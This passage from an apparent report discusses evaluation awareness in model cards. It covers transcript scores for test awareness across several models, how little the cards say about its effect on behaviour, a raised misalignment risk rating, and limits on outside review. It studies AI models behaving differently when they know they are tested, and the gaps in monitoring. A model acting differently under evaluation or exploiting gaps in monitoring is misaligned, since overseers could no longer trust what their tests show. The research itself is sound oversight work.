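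For the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. All of these transcripts are tests, so comparing models can't show how often the pipeline detects awareness that isn't there. The rise from 32% to 43% could mean that the models have become more aware or that the tools read the newer ones differently. In cheema's view, the more serious omission is that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

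So far, behaviour seems to have affected the overall judgement more than internal evidence has. The September card raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. In September, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

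Outside reviewers could run the missing comparisons if they had access to the models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, assessed Anthropic's argument from the written report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers expect different terms in future. If they had access to the models, the easiest first comparison would be to give Anthropic's investigator the same transcripts without the activation descriptions and count how many of the ten patterns it still finds.
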